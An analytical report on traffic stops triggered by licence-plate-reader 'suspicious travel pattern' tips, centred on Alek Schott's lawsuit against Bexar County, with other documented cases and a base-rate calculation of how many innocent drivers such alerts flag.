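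It is unclear how much of the work of selecting cars is done by software. According to the Associated Press, an algorithm flags unusual travel for a person to inspect. But in a budget request for 2024, the agency described a system that checks plates against hot lists to help identify suspicious travel patterns. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an agent can put a car on a hot list after deciding its past trips look odd, as police did in Westchester.

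People certainly exchange many of the tips. The reporters obtained more than 70 pages of messages from June and July 2025 from a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway, where Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies discussed vehicles. They suspected some drivers because of little more than a quick trip to the border region and back. Group members could find out whether a car was a rental and whether its driver worked for a ride-hailing service, and they shared US citizens' home addresses and social media profiles.

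The agency calls a vehicle's usual movements its "pattern of life". An article on the ACLU of Maine's website traces the term to aerial surveillance in the Iraq war, when analysts looked for people planting roadside bombs. It adds that police departments around the country regularly gave "pattern of life" as their reason for searching Flock's records. Those searches suggest that the idea has spread well beyond the border, but officers ran them, so they don't show that Flock's software was producing the alerts.

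### Keeping tips out of court

Officers in the cases the Associated Press found justified stops that began with a tip by citing speeding, a missed turn signal, tinted windows or an air freshener hanging from the mirror. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, testified that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for" under the Texas traffic code.

Babb also said that when he wrote up whisper stops, he typically used the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge", which acknowledged a tip without revealing much. A defence lawyer who didn't know the phrase could easily overlook it.

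Former officials told the Associated Press that the Border Patrol tried to keep the program out of police reports and court documents. It proposed dropping charges rather than reveal where its hidden plate readers were and how it used them. Customs and Border Protection also told local governments in Arizona and Texas to withhold records from the reporters. In Texas, it argued that disclosure would put officers at risk and help people avoid detection.

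The agency has a good reason to hide the cameras' locations, because smugglers who know them can drive around the cameras. But that doesn't justify hiding from a judge that a tip existed, because judges can review sensitive evidence in private. The ACLU of Maine's article calls hiding such tips "parallel construction", a term the Drug Enforcement Administration used for concealing leads that came from National Security Agency surveillance.

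### The furniture mover's cash

In February 2025 Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a pickup and trailer towards Brownsville, on the Mexican border. He worked for a small company that takes furniture, clothing and other belongings to families in Mexico, and his load came from immigrant communities in South Carolina. In Kingsville, Texas, Officer Richard Beltran stopped him for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop and said the truck could contain contraband, according to police and court records that PBS describes.

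Beltran used plate-reader data to question Gutierrez Lugo about his route. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, and Beltran and Border Patrol agents found no contraband. But he was carrying thousands of dollars, so Beltran arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised criminal activity. Prosecutors never charged him, but they tried to take the cash, the pickup and the trailer before giving up.

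If the driver was speeding, the stop itself was probably lawful. Most of the harm came afterwards, when police treated the cash in the truck as a sign that the tip was right. The company's customers usually paid in cash, so looking inside the truck couldn't clear him.

### Schott's overnight trip

Schott sells and demonstrates equipment for pipeline companies, some of them in the oilfields between San Antonio and the border. On 15 March 2022 he drove his black pickup from the Houston area to Carrizo Springs and spent the night at a Holiday Inn. The next morning he met a new colleague at the hotel, and they drove together to a customer's site to test an engine. He then dropped her off at her vehicle and started for home.

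Federal agents knew about Schott's overnight trip, his hotel and his meeting with a female colleague, according to court records that the Associated Press reviewed. They asked Bexar County sheriff's deputies to stop him. Highway plate readers could have recorded most of the drive, but they are unlikely to have shown that two people met at a hotel and left in one vehicle. The agents probably had another source too, and Babb testified that they watched travel patterns through plate scans and other technology. The case is therefore good evidence that agents acted on innocent travel, but weaker evidence that an algorithm chose Schott.

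His trip was also ordinary for the oil business. The Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023) in his lawsuit says that he expected to visit customers in south Texas about once a week. Anyone serving the same oilfields from Houston could make similar short trips towards the border.

### An hour beside Interstate 35

The complaint gives the fullest account of the stop. Schott's lawyers wrote it to win a case, but for most of the events they cited time-stamped recordings from the deputies' body cameras and Schott's dashcam.

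At 11:12 a.m. Schott passed Babb's patrol car, which was parked on the grass beside the highway south of San Antonio. Babb pulled out, checked Schott's plate twice and stopped him at about 11:15. He said Schott had been "drifting over that fog line pretty hard", meaning the painted line at the edge of the road. Schott's dashcam showed the truck staying in its lane. It did not record the sound of tyres on the rumble strip or the truck's lane-departure warning.

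Babb promised a warning rather than a ticket, but first had Schott sit in the patrol car and answer questions about his job, his home and the trip. He then said he belonged to a criminal interdiction unit, which looks for drug and human smuggling on highways. About ten minutes after promising the warning, he asked to search the truck. Schott said he would "prefer not", and Babb called for a drug dog. An officer needs reasonable suspicion of another crime to prolong a traffic stop in this way. Babb told Schott that he had seen things through "behavioral analysis" that made him want to investigate further.

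The dog and its handler, Deputy Martin Molina, took about twenty minutes to arrive. Babb gestured at his body camera and told Molina he didn't want to say too much. He then said the truck was "the one I've been looking for, they've been tracking it", and that it had been travelling in tandem with another vehicle.

In the complaint, Schott's lawyers called these statements false. The tandem claim was probably false, though agents might have misread the two colleagues' vehicles at the hotel. But the lawyers later learned that federal agents had been watching Schott. Christie Hebert, one of his lawyers, told the Associated Press that the Institute for Justice had taken the case as a clear example of an unconstitutional stop and then found "something much larger".

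The tip may also explain an odd remark earlier in the stop, when Babb asked Schott whether police had stopped him on the way south and said that they probably had. The lawyers took this to mean that driving through the county was enough to get someone stopped. Babb may instead have been thinking of other officers who received the same tips.

The dog walked around the truck and several times tried to leave it for the grassy ditch. Strong-smelling roadkill lay nearby. When Molina brought the dog back to the driver's door, it sat and looked at him. He gestured upwards and made a noise, and the dog jumped up and barked. Molina reported a positive alert, which the complaint alleges he prompted.

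An alert can give police probable cause to search a vehicle without a warrant. Babb, Molina and a third deputy spent about 40 minutes searching the truck. They found food wrappers, clothes, a hard hat, papers, work equipment and two children's car seats. More than an hour after taking Schott's license, Babb returned it with a written warning for failing to stay in a single lane. The warning stated that no search had taken place.

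### From complaint to trial

Schott complained to the sheriff's internal affairs department, where an investigator found no policy violations. Another officer told him to sue if he didn't like how the office did business, according to his later lawsuit. The county paid Schott $7,268.46 for damage to his truck, including scratches from the dog. That settlement didn't cover the stop itself, and he sued Babb, Molina, Sheriff Javier Salazar and the county in June 2023.

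The Bexar County Sheriff's Office found that Babb had switched off his patrol car's forward-facing camera by hand at about 11:13, when the car was already moving and eight seconds before his body camera began recording. The finding appears in the office's *Response to Grievance* (2024), which upholds an order dismissing him. The earlier complaint had said the car had no forward-facing camera. Babb first reported that he had failed to activate the camera by mistake. Around 12 April 2022, the day Schott told internal affairs about his own dashcam video, Babb wrote in a second report that the camera had been "inoperable". The office judged that report untruthful.

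Babb told his superiors that he had flicked the switch out of habit and hadn't known the camera was off. His lawyer argued that nobody was questioning the stop itself and that the county was punishing him because of the lawsuit. The order deals only with the camera and the report, so it isn't an admission that the stop was unlawful. It does support Schott's account, because it weakens Babb's credibility and because his camera might have settled whether the truck drifted. As of June 2024, Babb could still appeal to the county's civil service commission.

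### What the jury decided

Putman (2026) reported in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, a story for the police news site Police1, that the jury found the county liable. She wrote that the verdict centred on the lack of a traffic violation and the county policy or custom behind the stop.

Schott needed to prove the second point because a US county is responsible for an employee's violation of someone's rights only if the county's own policy or established custom caused it. The jury therefore not only disbelieved one deputy but also found that a county policy or custom caused the violation. In the complaint, Schott's lawyers described the custom as using traffic stops to search drivers without any basis for suspecting a crime. A county could have such a custom whether its deputies chose cars based on federal tips or their own hunches.

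It is unclear what damages, if any, the jury awarded, whether it also found Babb or Molina personally liable, and whether the county has appealed. In early December, the Institute for Justice's case page, *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*, still listed the case as active. But the page didn't mention the verdict, so that status may have been out of date.

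Kirkpatrick (2026) named the sheriff as the losing party in *Houston area man wins Fourth Amendment case against Bexar sheriff*. This does not necessarily conflict with Putman's account, because a suit against a sheriff in his official capacity is legally a suit against the county.

The Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) describes the institute's victory in much broader terms, calling the county's practice "an unconstitutional traffic stop scheme" that relied on mass surveillance. The finding of a policy or custom gives some support to the word "scheme". "Strikes down" goes too far, because a jury can hold a county liable but only a judge can order it to end a practice. Schott's complaint asked for such an order, so the verdict could lead to one.

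Some commentators went further than the institute. Charles (2026), in *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme*, made artificial intelligence the main issue. Fox (2026), in *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the verdict "an indictment of the modern mass surveillance dragnet". But the county could have lost on the same grounds if an anonymous caller had supplied the tip, though the jurors may well have disliked the surveillance. The Border Patrol was not a defendant, and the verdict doesn't establish that its monitoring is illegal or set a precedent for other courts.

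### A messaging group, a fusion center and Flock

Accounts of the case differ over who sent the tip. The Associated Press attributes it to Border Patrol agents and says Babb was in the Northwest Highway group with them. The San Antonio Current, a local newspaper, tagged its story on the verdict, *Federal jury finds Bexar County Sheriff's Flock surveillance-powered traffic stops unconstitutional* (Koithan, 2026), with "fusion centers", which are offices where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence.

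At his disciplinary hearing in June 2024, Babb told a superior that officers on Interstate 35 used WhatsApp to look for human smugglers and that "There are fusion centers on What's App". Fusion-center staff may have belonged to the same groups, or Babb may have been loosely calling the groups themselves fusion centers. Border Patrol agents most likely supplied the tip, probably through the chat. Babb deleted the chat from his phone, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages.

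Koithan also writes in the headline that Flock's surveillance powered the stops, but nothing in the Associated Press account ties Flock's data to Schott's stop. The Border Patrol had access to at least 1,600 Flock readers in 22 states for a time, as well as to data from two of Flock's competitors, Rekor and Vigilant. Flock told the reporters in 2025 that it had paused its pilot programs with Customs and Border Protection. The Border Patrol also had its own cameras in Texas and could use the drug agency's network, so it could have followed a truck from Houston to Carrizo Springs without Flock. Flock's data may have been used, but that can't be confirmed without the agents' search records.

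### How often the county found anything

According to the complaint, the sheriff's office reported 536 searches during traffic stops in 2022 and found contraband in 115 of them, or about 21%. Contraband can also be a very small amount of a drug. Babb told Schott that the dogs would react to the end of a marijuana cigarette in an ashtray.

This success rate is about twice what Babb's "nine times out of ten" remark implied. For both to be right, deputies would have had to leave more than 600 empty searches out of the records. More likely, he was exaggerating to soothe an annoyed driver, or his smuggling unit found things less often than other deputies did. But some empty searches probably did go unrecorded, as the complaint alleges. Schott's warning slip is an example.

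Police across Texas made about 7.2 million stops in 2022 and conducted searches during around 380,000 of them, according to the institute's case page. They found contraband in fewer than half of those searches. That figure is too imprecise for a close comparison with Bexar County, and departments may also differ in what they search for.

The county's total covers all searches, including those unrelated to federal tips. No published count shows how many drivers Bexar County deputies stopped at the Border Patrol's request, or how many of those drivers were carrying anything illegal. The jury's finding of a policy or custom suggests that the problem went beyond Schott. He told the Associated Press that he assumed that for every person who fought back, a thousand others had gone through the same thing. Matching each tip in the Northwest Highway messages with the stop that followed might allow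 a better estimate, though at least one participant had set the messages to disappear.

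## What the other documented stops show

Stanley's October article also describes a stop on the way from New Orleans to Florida, another near Green Bay, Wisconsin, and an encounter at the Mexican border. He concluded that such experiences are "part of a larger trend", and TechSpot read the cases as stops based on plate-reader data alone. Police clearly do treat lawful travel as suspicious, but these cases can't show how often or whether it is becoming more common. None of them clearly began with a travel pattern alone.

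### Grace Knowles's road trip

Knowles was between jobs in September 2025 and had driven through Oregon, Texas and Louisiana. She left New Orleans for Florida one morning and noticed a police car behind her. She told Stanley that she was driving at a normal speed when the officer pulled her over. The officer said she had been in the left lane too long, which she took to be an excuse.

He asked Knowles what she was doing and where she had come from, then wanted proof that she had been in New Orleans. He relaxed when he saw the whiskey museum pamphlet. He said he wasn't a regular cop but part of the FBI, and that when he scanned her plate he had seen "suspicious travel patterns", which Knowles thought was how he had worded it.

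She was shaken, and he invited her into his car to see his screen, perhaps because she looked unconvinced. It showed a map of the United States with circles where her car had been. When he clicked, a photograph of her license plate came up. She asked how he could see her plates, and he told her the cameras were everywhere, including on the backs of highway signs.

Stanley wrote that a surveillance system "had decided" Knowles's travel was suspicious. Knowles's account fits a history search equally well. The officer may have looked up her plate while driving behind her and drawn his own conclusion from the map. An ordinary look-up could produce both the map and the photograph. A software alert may also have led him to follow her, or a warning may have appeared when he entered the plate. Knowles couldn't have known which of these happened.

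It is also unclear whom he worked for. Knowles was sure he said FBI and called himself a special agent, though not at first. FBI agents rarely make traffic stops, so he may have been a local officer assigned to a federal task force. That would explain the police car and the remark about not being a regular cop.

The story depends on one person's memory of a conversation from about a year earlier. The officer's mistake about New Orleans makes it more believable, because missing readings are a likely fault in these systems and an odd detail to invent. If she remembered correctly, he could see an innocent driver's travels across several states and thought a road trip was a good reason to question her. That would be troubling even if no algorithm flagged her.

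### The Wisconsin driver who went to Michigan

The court papers give a different reason for the stop of a Wisconsin man than Stanley and TechSpot do. Stanley wrote that police targeted him for a stop because he drove back and forth to Michigan, and TechSpot wrote that they stopped him "simply because" of those trips.

On 26 April 2025, deputies in Brown County got a Flock match on the car of a man wanted on a felony warrant in a domestic violence case. Cannabis Legalization News' *Flock Cameras Tracked a Driver to Michigan* explains that they couldn't find the car, so they tracked it from camera to camera. It went north through Marinette, Wisconsin, and into Michigan. Just before 4 p.m. a camera recorded it heading back towards Green Bay, and deputies set out to intercept it. A deputy pulled it over because the driver matched the wanted man's description, according to the charging document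 that 404 Media quotes.

The deputies cited the warrant and a suspended registration as grounds for the stop. A deputy then reported smelling raw marijuana and searched the car, although the driver refused consent. The search turned up 8.22 grams of marijuana, less than a third of an ounce, and a receipt from a dispensary in Menominee, Michigan. The man was also charged with bail jumping but was convicted only of possession.

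Deputies would presumably have stopped a wanted man wherever he had spent the day. But they later wrote in the complaint's probable cause section that earlier Flock readings showed him visiting Michigan frequently, and called the state a known source of marijuana. They drew this link to marijuana themselves from a history search, and it is weak. Marinette and Menominee face each other across the state line, so many people probably cross it for work or shopping.

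The driver in this case had been to a dispensary, but the deputies said they searched because of the smell. Cannabis Legalization News also corrects a radio station in Duluth, Minnesota, whose headline said a court had found Flock data sufficient for probable cause. No court had ruled on the question. The site points out that the public record contains only the police version of the stop.

### The grandmother and the casinos

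In the California encounter, officers asked a lawful permanent resident who lives in the Imperial Valley about her trips to casinos as she was crossing the border. When she asked whether she had done something wrong, they said it just seemed suspicious. The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026) describes the encounter under the heading "Pulling over grandma", although it was not a traffic stop.

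The Markup heard this, including the officers' words, second-hand from her grandson, Sergio Ojeda, a community organiser. Ojeda himself inferred the link to plate readers. Customs and Border Protection did not respond to questions.

Ojeda may well be right. A volunteer who leaves water for migrants had found a hidden plate reader outside a casino in neighbouring San Diego County. But the officers could have learned about the casinos in other ways, such as from something Ojeda said at an earlier crossing. They also didn't need a pretext, because US border officers may question anyone entering the country.

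Allen Stanks, who lives near some of the hidden cameras, told The Markup that people doing nothing illegal have no reason to worry. The grandmother's case is a fair counterexample, since visiting a casino is legal and she still had to explain herself. But if she was only questioned, the harm was much smaller than in the Texas stops.

### A Nissan near San Diego and bank records in Montana

In a federal court document in California, a Border Patrol agent gave "targeted analysis on vehicles exhibiting suspicious travel patterns" as his reason for singling out a Nissan Altima near San Diego, according to PBS. This is the nearest thing to an official admission in the documented stops. PBS doesn't report what he found or whether he knew anything else about the car.

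The Associated Press also found "numerous other examples" resembling the stops of Schott and Gutierrez Lugo, in court records from border communities and along smuggling routes in Texas and California. It gave no total. Several records cited suspicious travel, while others mentioned only a vague tip from the Border Patrol or an unnamed agency.

A vague tip may be based on something other than plate readings, such as financial data. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol units study people's financial activity and pass names to local police. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes one resulting stop, in Montana in May 2026. A Border Patrol analyst had noticed financial patterns he associated with the drug trade and had also reviewed the driver's criminal history. He alerted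 a state highway patrol sergeant, who stopped the driver for an obstructed license plate.

Officers tested the driver's blood and charged him with driving under the influence. Prosecutors later added a charge of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. Customs and Border Protection wouldn't disclose what financial activity it watches or whether it gets warrants. To the driver, this stop would have looked the same as one that began with a travel pattern.

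### The cases compared

The table covers the encounters described so far, including the Oklahoma search that a federal judge ruled unlawful in October.

| Case | Stated reason | Who noticed the pattern | What police found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Zayas, New York, March 2022 | Apparently speeding | Software, using a rule that officers set | Crack cocaine, cash and a handgun | Strong: official replies and court filings |
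| Alek Schott, Texas, March 2022 | Drifting over the lane line | Unknown; federal agents sent a tip | Nothing illegal | Strong: video, testimony and a verdict |
| Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, Texas, February 2025 | Driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone | Unknown; the Border Patrol asked for the stop | Cash but no contraband | Strong: police and court records |
| Wisconsin driver, April 2025 | Felony warrant and suspended registration | Officers | 8.22 grams of marijuana | Fairly strong: charging document, no defence account |
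| Grace Knowles, on the way to Florida, September 2025 | Too long in the left lane | Unknown | Nothing reported | Moderate: one detailed first-hand account |
| California grandmother, reported March 2026 | None needed at the border | Unknown | Nothing reported | Weak: second-hand, with plate readers inferred |
| Montana driver, May 2026 | Obstructed license plate | Border Patrol analyst, from financial data | Marijuana | Fairly strong, but not a travel-pattern case |
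| Nissan Altima, near San Diego | None given by PBS | Border Patrol agent; software's part unknown | Not reported by PBS | Fairly strong: the agent's own statement |
| Paul Thomas, New York | A tip from Vermont and short trips to New York City led police to watch for the car | Officer | Led to a prosecution | Fairly strong: court decision, but the judge never saw the readings |
| Oklahoma driver | None given by TechSpot | Officer | 91 pounds of methamphetamine | Strong: federal court ruling |

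### Whether a travel pattern was the only reason

The practice certainly exists, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on the word of the ACLU or an aggrieved motorist. Police or federal agents acknowledged in their own documents that they had used travel patterns to judge Zayas, the Wisconsin driver and the driver of the Altima.

TechSpot's word "solely" is much harder to support. The Wisconsin driver was wanted, police had a tip about Thomas before anyone looked up his trips, and the Oklahoma deputy noticed the car on the road first. Federal agents knew about Schott's hotel and his colleague. The Montana tip came from financial data and a criminal record.

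The Zayas case is the best candidate for a stop based on a travel pattern alone. Police had no suspect until a search of everyone's travel turned up his car, and the pattern was the only reason they started looking at him. But by the time they stopped him, they also had other data on him.

Plate readings may have been all that police had on Knowles and the driver of the Altima, but that can't be determined without knowing what else was on the officers' screens. So the cases may include a stop based purely on a pattern alert, but none is confirmed.

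"Solely" can also refer to the legal grounds for a stop, but in that sense it is usually wrong, because police also cited a violation or a warrant in most of the traffic stops. If the violation was real, the stop may have been lawful even though the officer wouldn't have stopped that car if the software hadn't flagged its travel pattern.

### Whether such stops are increasing

Stanley is probably right that police make more of these stops than they used to, because they have more tools for making them. According to PBS, the Border Patrol's program began about a decade ago and has grown over the past five years. The Border Patrol's parent agency was due to receive more than $2.7 billion for border surveillance, including plate readers and artificial intelligence. In California, as many as 40 hidden readers appeared near the border after the state issued permits in the last months of the Biden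 administration.

According to Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*, Flock is still testing its pattern-search tool, so the tool probably led to few of the stops known so far.

More equipment doesn't necessarily mean more stops, because an agency could use better data to choose its targets more carefully and pull over the same number of cars or fewer. Repeated press reports also add little evidence of an increase, since Reason based its claim on the Associated Press investigation that Stanley also used, and Gil and TechSpot wrote about Stanley's article.

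The dates of the stops show no clear trend. Police stopped Zayas and Schott six days apart in March 2022, more than three years before Stanley first wrote about Flock's pattern tools. At least three of the other stops happened in 2025 and one in May 2026. Police probably made others in 2023 and 2024 that nobody has reported.

Cases also take a long time to become public. 404 Media reported the Wisconsin arrest more than 15 months after it happened, and Knowles's story took about 13 months to appear. A count of known cases would therefore be too low for 2026. It would also be too low for the years before 2025, when fewer reporters and lawyers were looking.

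The Northwest Highway messages that the Associated Press obtained give some indication of how common the tips are. They come to more than a page a day from one chat group. But the number of pages isn't a count of stops, and some messages concerned drivers whom police had already pulled over.

Stanley also repeats the Institute for Justice's statement that Bexar County put thousands of other drivers through the same routine as Schott. At the search rate the county reported for 2022, the total would pass 2,000 in about four years. That makes "thousands" believable for roadside searches in general, but it doesn't show how many began with a federal tip.

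### How cases come to light

Most drivers whom police stop because of a travel pattern probably never learn the reason, so the known cases must be a small part of the total. Knowles learned it only because the officer who stopped her was unusually talkative. Schott had a dashcam and a public-interest law firm. A driver with neither would have found it hard to prove that the lane violation was false.

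Mistaken plate readings come to light much more easily than mistaken pattern alerts. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) collects cases in which misreadings led police to stop, detain or jail people. In Sherwood, Arkansas, officers detained a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the car. Within minutes the officers realised that a camera had misread the plate, and one officer talked about the cameras as they removed the handcuffs. An officer who finds nothing after a pattern alert has no misread plate to discover, and can let the driver go with a warning about driving in the left lane. The longer list of misreadings is therefore poor evidence that they are more common than mistaken pattern alerts.

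How a case comes to light also affects whether the driver is likely to be innocent. Civil-liberties groups look for sympathetic people whom police treated badly for no good reason. Criminal cases mostly involve drivers who had something illegal in the car, because prosecutors don't charge the others, whose lawyers then never get to ask for the records. Police found drugs in four of the ten cases in the table, but that 40% doesn't measure how often travel patterns are right, because a different mix of lawsuits and prosecutions could have produced almost any percentage.

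## How many innocent drivers an alert catches for each guilty one

Software that wrongly flags only a tiny share of innocent drivers can still flag more innocent people than criminals, because nearly everyone on the road is innocent. This problem underlies Stanley's 2025 question about sweeping in "vastly larger numbers of innocent people". Tom's Hardware turned that question into a warning that such systems will catch more innocent people than wrongdoers. In the October 2026 article, Stanley wrote that "more and more innocent people may be stopped in this way". That could happen even if most flagged drivers were guilty, since he was describing the number of innocent people stopped, not their share of all stops.

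### The formula

The ratio of innocent to guilty drivers flagged depends on three quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of screened drivers who are committing the crime police are looking for. The alert flags a share, s, of those guilty drivers. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of innocent drivers it flags.

Among N drivers, pN are guilty and the alert flags psN of them. The other (1 − p)N drivers are innocent, and the alert flags (1 − p)fN of them. Precision, the share of flagged drivers who are in fact guilty, is the number of guilty drivers flagged divided by everyone flagged. N cancels out, which leaves:

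precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The warning holds when the alert flags more innocent drivers than guilty ones, so when (1 − p)f is larger than ps. Dividing both by pf gives the condition:

s/f < (1 − p)/p

The left-hand side is how many times more likely the alert is to flag a guilty driver than an innocent one, and the right-hand side is the number of innocent drivers on the road for each guilty one. If there are 1,999 innocent drivers for every drug courier, the alert must be 1,999 times more likely to flag a courier than an innocent driver for even half of the drivers it flags to be guilty.

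### A million drivers

Nobody has published real values for a pattern alert, so the numbers below are only an illustration. Suppose software screens 1,000,000 drivers and 1 in 2,000 is carrying a drug shipment. If the software catches 80% of those 500 couriers, it flags 400. If it also flags 1% of the 999,500 innocent drivers, that adds 9,995 people. Precision, the share of flagged drivers who are couriers, is then 3.8%, with about 25 innocent drivers flagged for each courier.

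A vendor could truthfully call this software 99% accurate, because it classifies 99% of all drivers correctly.

| Base rate | False alarm rate | Couriers flagged | Innocent drivers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1% | 400 | 9,995 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.1% | 400 | About 1,000 | 29% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.04% | 400 | About 400 | 50% |
| 1 in 50 | 1% | 16,000 | 9,800 | 62% |

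Even if the false alarm rate is cut to a tenth, the software still flags five innocent drivers for every two couriers. It flags equal numbers of each only when it wrongly flags about 1 innocent driver in 2,500.

The ACLU's warning doesn't hold in the last row, where the software is no better than in the first but couriers are 40 times more common. A base rate of 1 in 50 is hard to believe for ordinary traffic, but more plausible if police screen a small group of cars, such as those that passed near all three burglaries in a series. The warning therefore applies much more strongly to a search through everyone's travel than to a narrow one.

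The 29% in the table is also optimistic, because it assumes that the software can become ten times more selective without missing any more couriers, which it usually can't. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) describes this trade-off in police software generally, where a higher alert threshold may prevent wrongful interventions but could let real threats through. If the stricter setting caught only 40% of couriers, it would flag 200 of them along with the same 1,000 innocent drivers, and precision would be about 17%.

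Officers couldn't stop 10,000 people. A department with time for 50 stops a week would have to ignore most of the alerts, which limits how many innocent drivers it stops. But if officers picked the 50 at random, about 48 of those drivers would still be innocent. Officers would do better only if they could tell which alerts were more likely to be correct.

According to Schneier, Westchester County alone scans over 16 million plates a week, counting many cars more than once. If each car were scanned ten times, that would be 1.6 million cars, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 1,600 innocent drivers every time the software ran.

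Running the search every week adds more false alarms over time. If the software had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each innocent driver each week, independent of earlier weeks, it would flag about 5% of them at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly. The hospital technician who drives to Boise every second Friday will have the same habits next month, while the software may never flag a neighbour who works from home.

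### Why the ACLU's 1% is not a false alarm rate

The ACLU's figure in Greenwood's story, less than 1% of scanned vehicles linked to crime, is different from f. It would be the same if the cameras had no pattern software, whereas f describes mistakes that an alert makes about innocent drivers.

The figure is closer to a base rate. If 1% of drivers were guilty, there would be 99 innocent drivers for each guilty one, and an alert that caught 80% of the guilty would have to flag fewer than about 0.8% of the innocent to be right more than half the time. If fewer drivers were guilty, that false alarm rate would have to be even lower.

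It's a rough base rate, though. It covers every kind of wrongdoing, including car theft, so the share of cars carrying drug shipments is presumably much smaller. If the ACLU counted only vehicles that police already knew about, it also missed couriers whom nobody had reported.

The false alarm rate, f, should be the easiest of the three inputs to estimate, because when hardly anyone is guilty it nearly equals the share of all drivers the software flags. In the first row of the table, the software flags 10,395 drivers in a million, or 1.04%, and the true false alarm rate is 1%. A police department could estimate f this closely without stopping anybody, by dividing the number of cars flagged by the number screened. No department seems to have published both numbers.

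Estimating s is harder because police don't know about the couriers they missed. They could check whether the software would have flagged drivers whom other officers caught with drugs in unrelated stops. That would give a rough estimate, since couriers caught by chance may drive differently from those who aren't caught.

### How often searches find anything

The only two figures for pattern alerts themselves are offhand. The former Border Patrol agent cited an 85% success rate, while Deputy Joel Babb said searches find nothing "nine times out of ten."

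If 1 in 2,000 drivers is a courier and the software catches 80% of them, the formula shows that a precision of 85% requires wrongly flagging only about 1 innocent driver in 14,000, compared with about 1 in 280 for a precision of 10%. The 85% figure is very hard to believe for software that uses only places and times. It is easier to believe if the agents were choosing among cars they already had some reason to watch, because couriers would be more common in that group.

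The other evidence is about traffic searches in general. Texas police carried out just under a million searches during traffic stops in 2019 and found contraband in about one in five, according to Techdirt's *Texas Cops Engage In Millions Of Roadside Searches, Find Nothing Illegal* (2020). Police departments reported their own figures to a state commission, which combined several types of search.

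The Institute for Justice (2023) gives a total of around 380,000 for 2022, well under half the 2019 number. Police may have searched far fewer cars after the pandemic began, but it seems at least as likely that departments changed what they counted. Either way, the statewide figures are too unreliable to support more than a rough estimate.

Bexar County's success rate of 21% is close to the older state figure. In Schott's complaint, the Institute for Justice (2023) says that over two years the share of the county's traffic stops that included a search rose, while the number of searches that found contraband fell. Both changes would be expected if deputies had started searching people on weaker grounds. But the complaint doesn't give the earlier years' numbers, and the institute was arguing for its client.

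Some Texas agencies report far better results. Hoodline's *I-35 Bust Bonanza Between Dallas and Austin Raises Eyebrows* (2026) summarises a Houston Chronicle analysis of five years of official reports, in which several departments along I-35 said they had found contraband in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of their logged vehicle searches. If that is right, highway officers can be very good at choosing which cars to search, and the 21% from Bexar County is well below what they can achieve.

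Academics and civil-liberties advocates doubt the numbers. Leaving out empty searches, as Bexar County may have done with Schott's, would inflate a success rate. But a department that found something in 20 of 100 searches would have to leave out 70 of the 80 empty ones to report a rate of two-thirds. A more innocent explanation for the high rates is that these officers mostly search after they smell marijuana or see drugs, in which case their success depends very little on travel patterns.

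Even accurate search figures would probably overstate the precision of an alert. Suppose police stop 100 flagged drivers, search 20 and find something in four of the cars. The success rate is 20% for searches but only 4% for stops. A half-smoked joint also counts as contraband, although the alert was meant to find traffickers. Search figures can also understate precision, because an alert can correctly flag a courier who has already made a delivery and is driving home with an empty car.

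### A second check by an officer or a dog

Officers don't have to act on every alert, and a decent second check can raise precision substantially. If an officer reviewed the 400 couriers and 9,995 innocent drivers from the first example, kept 90% of the couriers and cleared 80% of the innocent drivers, 360 couriers and 1,999 innocent drivers would remain. Precision would rise from 3.8% to about 15%, and another check of the same quality would raise it to about 45%.

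By itself, a drug dog would have to be very accurate to keep innocent drivers from being the majority of those it flags. If it alerted to 90% of the cars with drugs, it could alert to no more than about 3.6% of the cars without them.

This arithmetic assumes that each check's mistakes are independent of the software's. An officer who looks at a plate history and agrees that it seems odd is mostly repeating the software's judgment. Roadside questioning can have the same problem. Babb told Schott about a driver who had guessed that Babb wasn't really looking for speeders. Because of that remark and the fact that the man was coming from a border town, Babb "searched the heck out of his car". If software had already flagged the man for visiting the border, the town would have counted against him twice.

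A dog's alert also loses independence when the handler is told what to expect. Before Deputy Martin Molina walked his dog around Schott's truck, Babb mentioned the tracking and called the driver "real nervous". The Institute for Justice says Schott was calm. After the dog alerted, Molina agreed that it was hard to know what the alert was about. One bad sniff can't establish how accurate drug dogs are. A fair test would use handlers who don't know which cars contain drugs, so they couldn't cue the dog.

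An officer who rejects an alert at a desk spares the driver the stop. Police question drivers and use dogs after stopping them, so these checks can reduce the number of innocent people whom police search or arrest, but all 9,995 innocent drivers have already had to pull over.

### Unequal cameras and unequal suspicion

So far the example has used one false alarm rate for everybody, but the rate probably varies between drivers, because the software can only find patterns where there are cameras. Someone who passes ten cameras on the way to work leaves a much fuller record than someone who passes one, and has more chances to fit a rule such as "seen near a known drug market four times in a month".

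If police put more cameras in poor neighbourhoods, residents there could have a higher false alarm rate even if they were no more likely to commit a crime. If that rate were 2% instead of 1%, the software would flag twice as many innocent people, and precision would fall from 3.8% to about 2% unless the extra cameras also caught more couriers. Nobody seems to have measured whether pattern alerts have this effect.

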